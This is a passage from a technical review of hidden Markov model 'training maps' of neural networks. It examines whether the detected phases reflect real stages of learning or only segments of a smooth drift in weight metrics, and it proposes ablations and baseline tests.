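The more important comparison is whether the boundaries agree. The 15 states of the L2 model might subdivide the six states and keep all their boundaries, in which case the other 13 metrics mostly made the map coarser. Or they might cut across the six, which would mean that the norm and the other metrics change at different times. Hu and colleagues report the counts but don't compare the labels or say whether the L2-only map of modular addition has the same fork.

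### No later ablation

No one seems to have run an ablation on the metrics behind training maps, removing them one at a time to see which matter. Van der Wal and colleagues used all 14 metrics at every model size. Elgaar and Amiri's sensitivity check varied the number of states but not the metrics. Guan replaced the metrics with compressed weights, but for different networks, so there is no 14-metric map to compare with. *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* comes closest, but it ranks 53 candidate metrics and does not refit an existing map without some of its inputs.

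### Weight size fills most of the observation

Six of the metrics in the observation closely follow the size of the weights. Multiplying every weight in a network by 1.01, with the biases unchanged, changes L1, L2, the average and median weight, the trace, λmax and the average singular value by 1%, and the two variances σ(w) and σ(λ) by 2%. Only the two ratios and the three bias metrics stay the same. Of the nine metrics that change, the average, the median and the trace are poor guides to size in practice, because positive and negative weights largely cancel in them.

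The overlap between metrics affects k-means most directly. If the overall size of the weights shifts by one standard deviation, six coordinates move and the squared distance grows by 6, whereas a shift of one standard deviation in sparsity moves one coordinate and adds 1. A full-covariance HMM doesn't count the same change six times, but its input still contains little information about anything other than weight size.

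The metrics include no measure of behaviour. Elgaar and Amiri's results show why such an omission matters. Besides fitting the HMM, they tracked the gradient noise scale, which is the total variance of the update direction from batch to batch, divided by the squared length of the average direction. For example, a variance of 12 and an average length of 2 give a noise scale of 12/4 = 3. In networks of 14 to 70 million weights, the noise scale was higher under random order than under the three curricula. The HMM, which put all four orderings through one sequence of states, did not use the noise scale as a metric. Including it might have produced a forked map from the same runs.

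### Accuracy and probes in PolyPythias

PolyPythias allows the most direct comparison, because van der Wal and colleagues applied several measurements to the same runs. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions and also used probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal signals to test whether those signals contain a certain kind of information. The seven probing tasks included parts of speech, grammatical relations, named entities and sentiment.

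The paper uses these results to describe an initial learning phase between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and a "critical" phase between steps 10,000 and 100,000. It is inconsistent about which phase contains most of the learning. A heading in its discussion says the second, but the text just below says the first. The probe results support the first, since most of the scores climb quickly from about step 1,000 and level off near step 10,000.

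| Steps | Checkpoints | Accuracy and probes | Changes of HMM state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1,000 | 11 | Close to the untrained network | None |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 10 | Most probe scores reach nearly their final level | The first, at the four smaller sizes |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 90 | Internal signals settle; accuracy drops at some point, except at 410M | The second and third at every size, the first at 410M, the fourth at 70M and 160M |
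| After 100,000 | 43 | Answers go on settling | The fourth at 14M, 31M and 410M |

The last column follows the paper's table of state changes. The prose beside the table conflicts with it and would tie the map neatly to the initial phase. According to the table, nothing in the map corresponds to the probes levelling off near step 10,000. At the four smaller sizes, the levelling-off falls in the long gap between the first and second state changes.

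Checkpoint spacing may also contribute to the mismatch. Only 10 of the 154 checkpoints fall in the period when the probe scores rise most, so giving that period its own state would add little to the likelihood. Refitting the HMM on the same metrics, with checkpoints spaced more evenly on a logarithmic scale, would show how much of the mismatch comes from spacing.

All ten 160M runs first change state at step 2,000, about when the learning rate peaks. The probes' internal directions also change fastest around then. This first change of state may therefore reflect the training schedule rather than anything the networks learned. It also falls within the period, between steps 1,000 and 5,000, in which other researchers have seen induction heads and similar components form in Pythia networks. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest looking for a link between the state changes and the formation of these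 components, but they warn that the early state changes may come at such similar steps in every seed that a correlation would provide little evidence. They think researchers may have to intervene in training instead.

### Phases in the shape of the representations

In 2025, Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, looked for phases in a network's representations, the lists of numbers that it computes internally for each piece of text. They ran checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo models on 15,000 text sequences and collected the final layer's representation of the last token. They then measured how many directions these representations really use:

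RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction. If two directions each have half the variance, RankMe is 2. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 1.38.

The training loss fell almost steadily, but RankMe changed direction twice. It collapsed while the learning rate was rising, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again. As it grew, the networks' predictions came to resemble the frequencies of short phrases in the training text, most closely near the end of this phase. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came later, while RankMe was shrinking. These links are correlations, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They analysed one training run per model, so they couldn't test whether the phases begin at the same step for every seed.

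An HMM that received RankMe as an input would probably place boundaries near RankMe's two turning points. The 14 metrics would lead it to do so only if the weights happened to change course at the same time. Both works cover 160M Pythia networks, so a researcher could compute RankMe for the ten PolyPythias runs of that size and check whether the HMM's boundaries fall near the turning points.

### Stages in the loss landscape

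Another line of work measures how the loss behaves around the current weights. The local learning coefficient is the exponent λ in V ≈ c · ε^λ, where V is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the current loss. If the loss is a quadratic bowl in d dimensions, λ is d/2. Each direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss lowers λ, so a low λ means that many changes to the weights don't affect the loss.

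*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked this coefficient through the training of small transformers and placed stage boundaries where its curve levels off or turns. A language model of about 3 million weights went through five stages. It first learned common word pairs, then longer phrases, then built the first part of its induction heads, then the second part, and finally settled. Many of the boundaries don't appear in the loss curve. The theory behind the coefficient strictly applies only where the loss is locally flat, which is rarely true in the middle of training, so the stages are credible mainly because separate tests of behaviour and structure support them.

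The second model in that work, which learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input, is a harder case for training maps. Two of its five stages consist mainly of changes in the embeddings and the layer normalisation. Hu and colleagues leave these components out of their metrics, so an HMM of the 14 metrics could miss the two stages completely unless the other weights also changed.

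### Breakthroughs hidden in an average

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026) show in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that the events that appear depend on what is measured. They trained a three-layer transformer to add three-digit numbers and followed 5,000 output digits through training. Their method, POLCA, splits the change in each digit's loss into contributions from movement along directions in weight space where the loss curves sharply. It then groups digits whose contributions change at similar times.

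| What they clustered | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with a breakthrough after the loss had flattened |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of each digit | 51% | 0% |
| Change in that loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split by direction (POLCA) | 97% | 36% |

Clustering the digits by their ordinary loss separated positions in the sum, such as the thousands digit, but the cases where the network has to carry a 1 emerged only after splitting the loss by direction. Part of the gap may come from selection, because POLCA produces clusters for many directions and the first column reports only the best. But carries made up 90% of one cluster even on the second direction alone. POLCA also found clusters for grammatical patterns, such as commas that close a parenthetical phrase, in a 40-million-weight network trained on Wikipedia.

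All four rows describe the same network, measured differently. The 14 metrics are averages over all of a network's matrices, so they can hide events much as an average over all digits can. Kangaslahti and colleagues didn't fit an HMM, so it is unknown whether any of their breakthroughs falls near a change of latent state.

### An ablation to run

A researcher who already has the 14 metrics can test how far a map depends on them without training any more networks.

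1. Fit the HMM to all 14 metrics from 30 random starting points. Keep the best fit, and record how far its labels differ from those of the next-best fits.
2. Remove one metric, or one group, and refit with the same runs, standardisation and number of states. Five natural groups are size (L1, L2, σ(w), λmax, μ(λ), σ(λ)), biases, the average and median weight, the two trace metrics, and L1/L2 alone.
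3. Match the new states to the old ones by choosing the numbering under which the most checkpoints keep their label. Six states have 720 numberings. The Hungarian algorithm, which Guan used to line up the hidden units of different networks, finds the best one without trying them all.
4. Score the labels by the share of checkpoints that agree and by Cohen's kappa.
5. Score the boundaries by the distance from each old boundary to the nearest new one, and count new boundaries that have no old one nearby.
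6. Repeat with BIC choosing the number of states afresh.

The 14 single-metric removals and the removals of the four groups with more than one metric require 18 refits, or 540 fits with 30 starts each. The scoring has a precedent in neuroscience. *Two dissociable axes of brain hierarchical dynamics track universal and population-specific effects* (2026) fitted HMMs with three to seven states to brain recordings from several random starts. One of its two criteria for choosing five states was the consistency of the labels, measured by the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two sequences differ.

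The following invented numbers illustrate the scoring. One run has 20 checkpoints, and the fit to all 14 metrics divides it into states A, B and C, with boundaries after checkpoints 6 and 13.

| Comparison | Boundaries after checkpoint | Same label | Kappa | Distance from old boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 metrics, another start | 6, 14 | 95% | 0.92 | 0, 1 |
| Without the bias metrics | 6, 12 | 95% | 0.92 | 0, 1 |
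| Without the size metrics | 5, 16 | 80% | 0.70 | 1, 3 |
| L2 alone, four states | 6, 10, 13 | 85% | 0.79 | 0, 0, and one extra |
| Three nearly equal blocks, no fitting | 7, 14 | 90% | 0.85 | 1, 1 |

In the third row, the new states cover 5, 11 and 4 checkpoints. Matching them to A, B and C, in that order, gives 5 + 7 + 4 = 16 of the 20 checkpoints the same label. Agreement by chance would be 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.34, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34) = 0.70.

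The first row gives the change in labels from a new starting point alone, and the other rows are compared with it. Removing the bias metrics changes no more labels than that, so this map doesn't depend on them. It does depend on the size metrics, since removing them changes four times as many labels. The fourth row shows why the baselines of Hu and colleagues need a boundary score. The L2-only model keeps both boundaries and adds a third, which splits state B in two. That split alone causes 15% of the labels not to match.

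The last row shows that a high score can be misleading, because cutting the run into nearly equal blocks without looking at any metric reproduces 90% of the labels. Boundaries also coincide easily when there are many states. For example, a 15-state model that visits each state once places 14 boundaries in a run of 154 checkpoints, and almost half of all possible positions lie within two checkpoints of one of them.

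Removing one metric at a time will probably make a map look more robust than it is. Without L2, the HMM still receives L1 and σ(w), which follow the same curve, so the labels may barely change even if weight size determines all of them. Removing metrics in groups is therefore more informative.

When the map forks, the researcher should also check which runs take each route. If a refit without the size metrics again put just two of the 40 modular addition runs on the direct route, the probability of their being the same two by chance would be 1 in 780. A match would be strong evidence that those two runs differed from the rest and that the fork didn't come from one family of metrics.

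## Testing the states against smooth change

A boundary between states may not mark an event, even if it remains when any group of metrics is removed. If all the metrics drift steadily, an HMM with five states will usually divide the drift into five segments, because it can only describe a run as a series of fixed Gaussians. Hu and colleagues call training on CIFAR-100 smooth, yet their HMM divides it into five states. To tell whether states are more than segments of a drift, a researcher has to know what the same method returns when nothing sudden happens.

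### Cutting a straight line into states

Suppose that one metric, standardised to have a standard deviation of 1, rises in a straight line without noise in ten identical runs of 154 checkpoints. If an HMM cuts the line into K equal slices, each slice covers 1/K of the range, so the values in it have a standard deviation of 1/K. Values with standard deviation σ have an average log density of −ln σ − 1.42 under their best-fitting Gaussian. Cutting the line into K slices therefore raises the log-likelihood by ln K per checkpoint.

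Two penalties offset this gain. Changes of state are improbable, so with five states each change lowers the log-likelihood by about 4.4, or roughly 180 over the 40 changes in ten runs. BIC also penalizes each parameter by 3.67 units of log-likelihood when there are 1,540 checkpoints. The table rounds all totals to the nearest ten.

| States | Standard deviation within a state | Gain in log-likelihood | Cost of changing state | BIC's charge | Net gain |
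|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1,070 | 50 | 30 | 990 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 2,480 | 180 | 120 | 2,180 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 3,830 | 390 | 610 | 2,830 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 4,610 | 560 | 1,610 | 2,440 |

BIC is best at about 12 states, although the line has no stages. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers the number to about nine, because splitting the line into slices much narrower than the noise doesn't improve BIC. When Hu and colleagues fitted an HMM to the L2 norm alone, BIC was best at 10 states for CIFAR-100 and 11 for MNIST, two tasks on which the norm rises steadily. These numbers are close to those for the line, but the best number of states depends on how many checkpoints there are, so the match may be partly luck.

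With all 14 metrics, the number of states BIC favours depends on the covariances. If every metric follows the same straight line, full covariances allow the HMM to treat the shared rise as one direction. The gain is still ln K per checkpoint, but each extra state now adds more than 120 parameters, and BIC is best at only three states. Real metrics don't all follow the same line. If some of them also bend smoothly, like a parabola, the gain triples to 3 ln K per checkpoint, and with almost no noise BIC is best at nine states. Smooth change could therefore easily produce the five or six states that most training maps have. With diagonal covariances, the HMM counts a shared rise 14 times, and BIC can favour dozens of states.

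### Spurious states in other fields

Economists ran into the same problem in the 1990s when they looked for breaks in the level or trend of integrated series. In an integrated series, the changes from step to step have a stable distribution but the level does not. A random walk is the simplest example. *Spurious Break* (Nunes, Kuan and Newbold, 1995) showed that an analyst who looks for one break in such a series can wrongly find one near the middle. *Spurious number of breaks* (Nunes, Newbold and Kuan, 1996) showed that BIC, also called the Schwarz criterion, finds far too many breaks in the same kind of series. A network's weights are running sums of updates, so metrics computed from them may well behave like integrated series.

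Schweiger, Saurabh and Pressé (2025), in *A cautious user's guide in applying HMMs to physical systems*, simulated a system that moves continuously in a single well, with only one resting position. The HMMs still returned "intermediate" states, and the same states appeared across different HMM programs. Schweiger and colleagues could also choose in advance which states the HMM would find by changing how they sampled the data. The equivalent choice in a training study is checkpoint spacing. Agreement between seeds, restarts or software packages is therefore weak evidence that states are real, because runs that drift alike will have their boundaries in the same places.

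Even when data come from true states, an HMM that ignores some of the data's structure can add false ones. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) generated data from two states, modelled on animal movement, and fitted HMMs with two to five states. They ran each experiment on 100 data sets of 5,000 observations. The table shows how often BIC favoured each number of states.

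| What the fitted HMM ignored | Two states | Three states | Four states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Drift of the mean within a state | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Stays that don't follow a geometric distribution | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Differences between individuals | 79% | 15% | 6% |

Training runs have all three of these features. Their metrics drift within a state, the time they spend in each state is much more regular than a geometric distribution allows, and seeds differ from one another. AIC did even worse, and when the data had drift it selected four or five states every time.

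Pohle and colleagues also tried the integrated completed likelihood (ICL), which replaces the likelihood in BIC with the likelihood of the single most probable path. ICL selected the correct number of states, two, in every data set with drift or irregular stays. ICL does not help when the data have no states. The scores in the straight-line table already use only the best path, so ICL would also favour about 12 states there.

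### Where smooth change puts the boundaries

If runs drift alike and noise is small, the best state boundaries are almost equally spaced in time, even for a metric that moves quickly at first and slowly later. Over a short stretch, the spread of the metric's values is roughly its speed times the length of the stretch, so the logarithm of the spread is roughly ln(speed) + ln(length). The best boundaries minimize the sum of this logarithm over all checkpoints. The speed terms add up to almost the same total wherever the boundaries lie, and the length terms have their lowest total when the stretches are equally long. For a metric that grows as the square root of the training step, the best four boundaries fall at almost exactly 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the run.

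Noise can hide a metric's movement where the metric changes slowly. A state boundary there improves the fit only a little, so the HMM puts more of its boundaries where the metric changes fast. A drift that slows down can therefore produce either states of equal length or states that grow steadily longer, depending on the noise.

### The spacing of the PolyPythias changes

The 14M runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied change state near steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000 of 143,000. The last three changes are each within 2,000 steps of the points that divide the training after the first change into four equal parts (39,500, 74,000 and 108,500). Three changes placed at random after step 5,000 would all fall this close to those points only about once in 7,000 tries.

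The table gives the average length of each state, in checkpoints. It omits the 410M size, whose averages mix runs with very different timings. The last column compares the HMM's labels with a division that keeps the first change and splits the rest of the run into four equal blocks.

| Size | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Same label as equal blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
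| 14M | 15 | 33 | 34 | 36 | 36 | 96% |
| 31M | 17 | 35 | 27 | 35 | 40 | 92% |
| 70M | 16 | 22 | 30 | 36 | 50 | 71% |
| 160M | 12 | 16 | 43 | 39 | 44 | 74% |

At the two smallest sizes, the HMM mostly marks one early change and divides the rest of training evenly. This suggests that the last three boundaries divide a gradual drift, but doesn't prove it, because real events can also be evenly spaced and the table shows averages over ten runs. The early change may instead reflect the learning-rate schedule.

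The uneven state lengths at 70M and 160M don't prove that the stages are real either. At 70M the states grow steadily longer, as they would in a noisy drift that slows down. The 160M runs fit that pattern less well, because the state length jumps from 16 checkpoints to 43 and then stays about the same. Only the metrics themselves could show whether something sudden happened near step 18,000, where the longer states begin.

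Smooth drift is a poor explanation for the two abnormal 410M runs, whose metrics jumped and then fell back.

### Guan's test on successive periods of data

In July 2026, Guan directly compared an HMM's states with equal blocks. The sequence in that study is made up of periods of calendar time, not steps of one training run, so the results are not direct evidence about stages of training. The tests would also work on training runs.

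Guan used two datasets, Fakeddit and Yelp reviews. Fakeddit contains Reddit posts with an image and a title, in six classes that range from true content to several kinds of misinformation. For Yelp, the classifiers had to predict each review's star rating, from one to five. Guan divided Fakeddit into 35 periods of 60 days, with 9,495 posts in each, and Yelp into 56 periods of 90 days, with 12,801 reviews in each. For each period, Guan trained ten small networks with different seeds. The left-to-right HMM received three principal components of the aligned weights, which account for only 11.47% of the variance for Fakeddit and 11.10% for Yelp. It divided the Fakeddit periods into 11 states and the Yelp periods into 15.

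Guan then tested every classifier on every other period. The score was macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Guan subtracted the test period's average from each score so that a difficult period would not distort the comparison. If the states are meaningful, classifiers should do better on periods in the same state as the one they were trained on.

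| Measure | Fakeddit | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, same state | +0.0929 | +0.0170 |
| Average score, different states | −0.0162 | −0.0014 |
| Gap between the two | 0.1092 | 0.0184 |
| Gap among pairs equally far apart in time | 0.0270 | 0.0056 |
| Gap after also removing the effect of the class mix | 0.0272 | 0.0054 |
| Gap for equal-length blocks, without these controls | 0.1041 | 0.0167 |

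Periods in the same state are also close in time, and classifiers generally do better on data from a similar date. Comparing only pairs equally far apart in time leaves about a quarter of the same-state advantage for Fakeddit and 30% for Yelp, so most of the raw advantage probably comes from closeness in time.

### The control for class mix

The remaining gap could come from changes in how common each class is. Guan measured differences in class mix with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions. For Fakeddit, it averaged 0.0119 between periods in the same state and 0.1053 between periods in different states. For Yelp, it averaged 0.0004 and 0.0316. These averages don't control for distance in time, so some of the difference would appear with any division into blocks.

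Class mix was also a better predictor of how well classifiers transferred between states than the distance between the states' weights. Its rank correlations with transfer were −0.878 for Fakeddit and −0.407 for Yelp, compared with −0.617 and −0.285 for weight distance. One could therefore object that the HMM is unnecessary and that class mix alone could divide the timeline. Guan responds by regressing the transfer scores on class mix, distance in time and whether the two periods share a state. For Fakeddit, sharing a state added 0.0375 to the score, a clear effect. The Yelp evidence is thin because the coefficient was −0.0003, which is practically zero. Guan still reports it as significant (p = 0.0234) because coefficients from shuffled data were mostly even lower.

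The p-values for these tests are probably too small as well. The 35 Fakeddit periods form 1,190 ordered pairs, and the main test shuffles the pairs for each seed as if they were independent. But pairs that share a period are not independent, because a period with unusual data affects every pair it belongs to.

### Equal-length blocks against the HMM

Guan's most informative comparison replaces the HMM's states with the same number of blocks of nearly equal length. For Fakeddit, these are two blocks of four periods and nine of three. The blocks produced a gap 95% as large as the HMM's for Fakeddit and 91% as large for Yelp, although choosing them required no data.

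Guan replies that a few large shifts dominate each timeline and almost any division into consecutive blocks will catch them, so the HMM only refines where the boundaries fall. The Fakeddit data give this some support, since one class, imposter content, is absent before period 14. But a timeline without sudden shifts would also give nearly the same gap for both divisions, because neighbouring periods are similar either way, so the comparison can't distinguish the two cases.

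Guan reports that the HMM's lead over equal blocks is significant, with p < 0.0001 on both datasets. However, the test shuffles the state labels of individual periods, which scatters each group's periods across the timeline. Any division into consecutive blocks should easily beat such scattered groups. A fairer test would compare the HMM with random divisions of the 35 periods into 11 consecutive blocks. There are about 131 million such divisions, and a sample of 10,000 would be enough.

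The raw comparison is also slightly biased against the HMM. Its states vary in length, so they contain more pairs of periods (114 for Fakeddit, against 78 for the equal blocks), and the extra pairs are further apart in time. The HMM still had a slightly larger gap. Guan's plots show a larger advantage for HMM states than for equal blocks at a given distance in time, which suggests that the HMM places its boundaries somewhat better. Computing the same time-controlled score for the equal blocks would measure the difference.

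### Simulated smooth runs

The most direct check for training runs is to apply the whole procedure to runs that are smooth by construction. *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* (2021), a review of HMMs fitted to brain activity, reports that neuroscientists commonly check their states by shuffling the data and fitting the HMM again. They have also built artificial data in which one state turns gradually into the next, and found that transitions in real recordings were faster than in the artificial data. For training runs, gradual artificial data are the better model, because shuffling destroys the drift along with any real stages and so would be too easy a test.

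A researcher could build smooth runs from existing metrics, without training any networks:

1. Fit a smooth curve to each metric of each run, and keep the differences between the curve and the real values.
2. Add these differences back in blocks of neighbouring checkpoints, in a random order and with all 14 metrics kept together, so that the noise is realistic.
3. Standardise the simulated runs, fit the HMM from the same number of random starts, and choose the number of states by BIC, exactly as for the real runs.
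4. Repeat this a few hundred times, and compare the numbers of states, the boundaries and any forks with those of the real map.

If the simulated runs have as many states as the real ones, the number of states is no evidence of stages. The result depends on how smooth the curves are. A very flexible curve can follow a real jump, and a very stiff one will miss ordinary bends, so the researcher should report results for several smoothness settings. The same check applies to forks, since smooth runs that drift at different speeds can also take different routes through a map.

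Two simpler tests need only the real runs. The first is to fit the model with four states and then with five. If the metrics drift smoothly, the boundaries move from 25%, 50% and 75% of the run to 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, but a boundary at a real jump should stay where it is. The second is to measure how far the metrics move between the two checkpoints on either side of a boundary. In a smooth drift, that distance is about the same as between any other neighbouring checkpoints.

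### Equal blocks and held-out seeds

One baseline for the regressions of Hu and colleagues is to divide every run into the same equal-length blocks. Every run would then have the same bag of states, so the regression could not explain any variation in convergence time. The HMM's states clearly beat this baseline on modular addition, but not on CIFAR-100 or MNIST. Even the modular addition result does not show that the states are discrete, because weight norms that shrink smoothly at different speeds could also produce it.

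Testing boundaries on held-out seeds is not enough, because a drift that all seeds share will also pass. Al-Zahli, Aly and Baldassano (2025) dealt with a similar problem in *Repeated Viewing of a Narrative Movie Changes Event Timescales in The Brain*, which used brain scans of 30 people watching film clips. They fitted an HMM to the average activity of half the participants to find event boundaries, then tested those boundaries on the other half by comparing activity patterns at moments 7.5 seconds apart. If the boundaries are real, two such moments should be more alike within an event than across a boundary.

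The fixed distance makes the test useful for training runs. Suppose a metric rises by 0.02 at every checkpoint. Two checkpoints ten apart then differ by 0.2, whether or not there is a boundary between them. If the metric also jumps by 0.5 at the boundary, checkpoints ten apart on either side of it differ by 0.7. Steady drift alone gives no difference between pairs that cross a boundary and pairs that don't, even if the boundaries carry over well to new seeds.

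Al-Zahli and colleagues judged significance by shuffling the order of the event lengths, which moves the boundaries but keeps the lengths. This would work badly for the 14M runs. Their final four states each span 33 to 36 checkpoints, so shuffling them would move the boundaries by only a few checkpoints. Boundaries drawn at random would be a better comparison.

### An outcome that the fit did not use

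A test on the metrics can show that they jumped, but not that the jump affected what the network can do. Al-Zahli and colleagues compared the events their HMM found with people's memory of the clips, which the HMM had not used. In two brain regions, people whose slow event structure weakened more over repeated viewings remembered the clips in more detail.

For language models, agreement between two checkpoints' answers to the same questions could serve as the counterpart of Guan's transfer score. If states reflect what a network can do, two checkpoints 10,000 steps apart should agree more often when they share a state than when a boundary lies between them. The existing accuracy tests give few pairs per run, but van der Wal and colleagues have released all the checkpoints, so others could run the questions on more of them. However, runs with different seeds change state at nearly the same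 steps, so answers that shift near step 38,000 in all ten 14M runs could equally reflect the learning-rate schedule or a stage of learning.

Modular addition suits this test better because its runs generalise at times that differ by thousands of epochs. A researcher could fit the HMM to half the seeds, use it to label the other half, and compare the networks' outputs on unseen sums at pairs of checkpoints a fixed number of epochs apart. Equal blocks have the same boundaries in every run, so they can't track when each run generalises. The simulated smooth runs are a harder baseline to beat because they can track this if their curves keep each run's timing.
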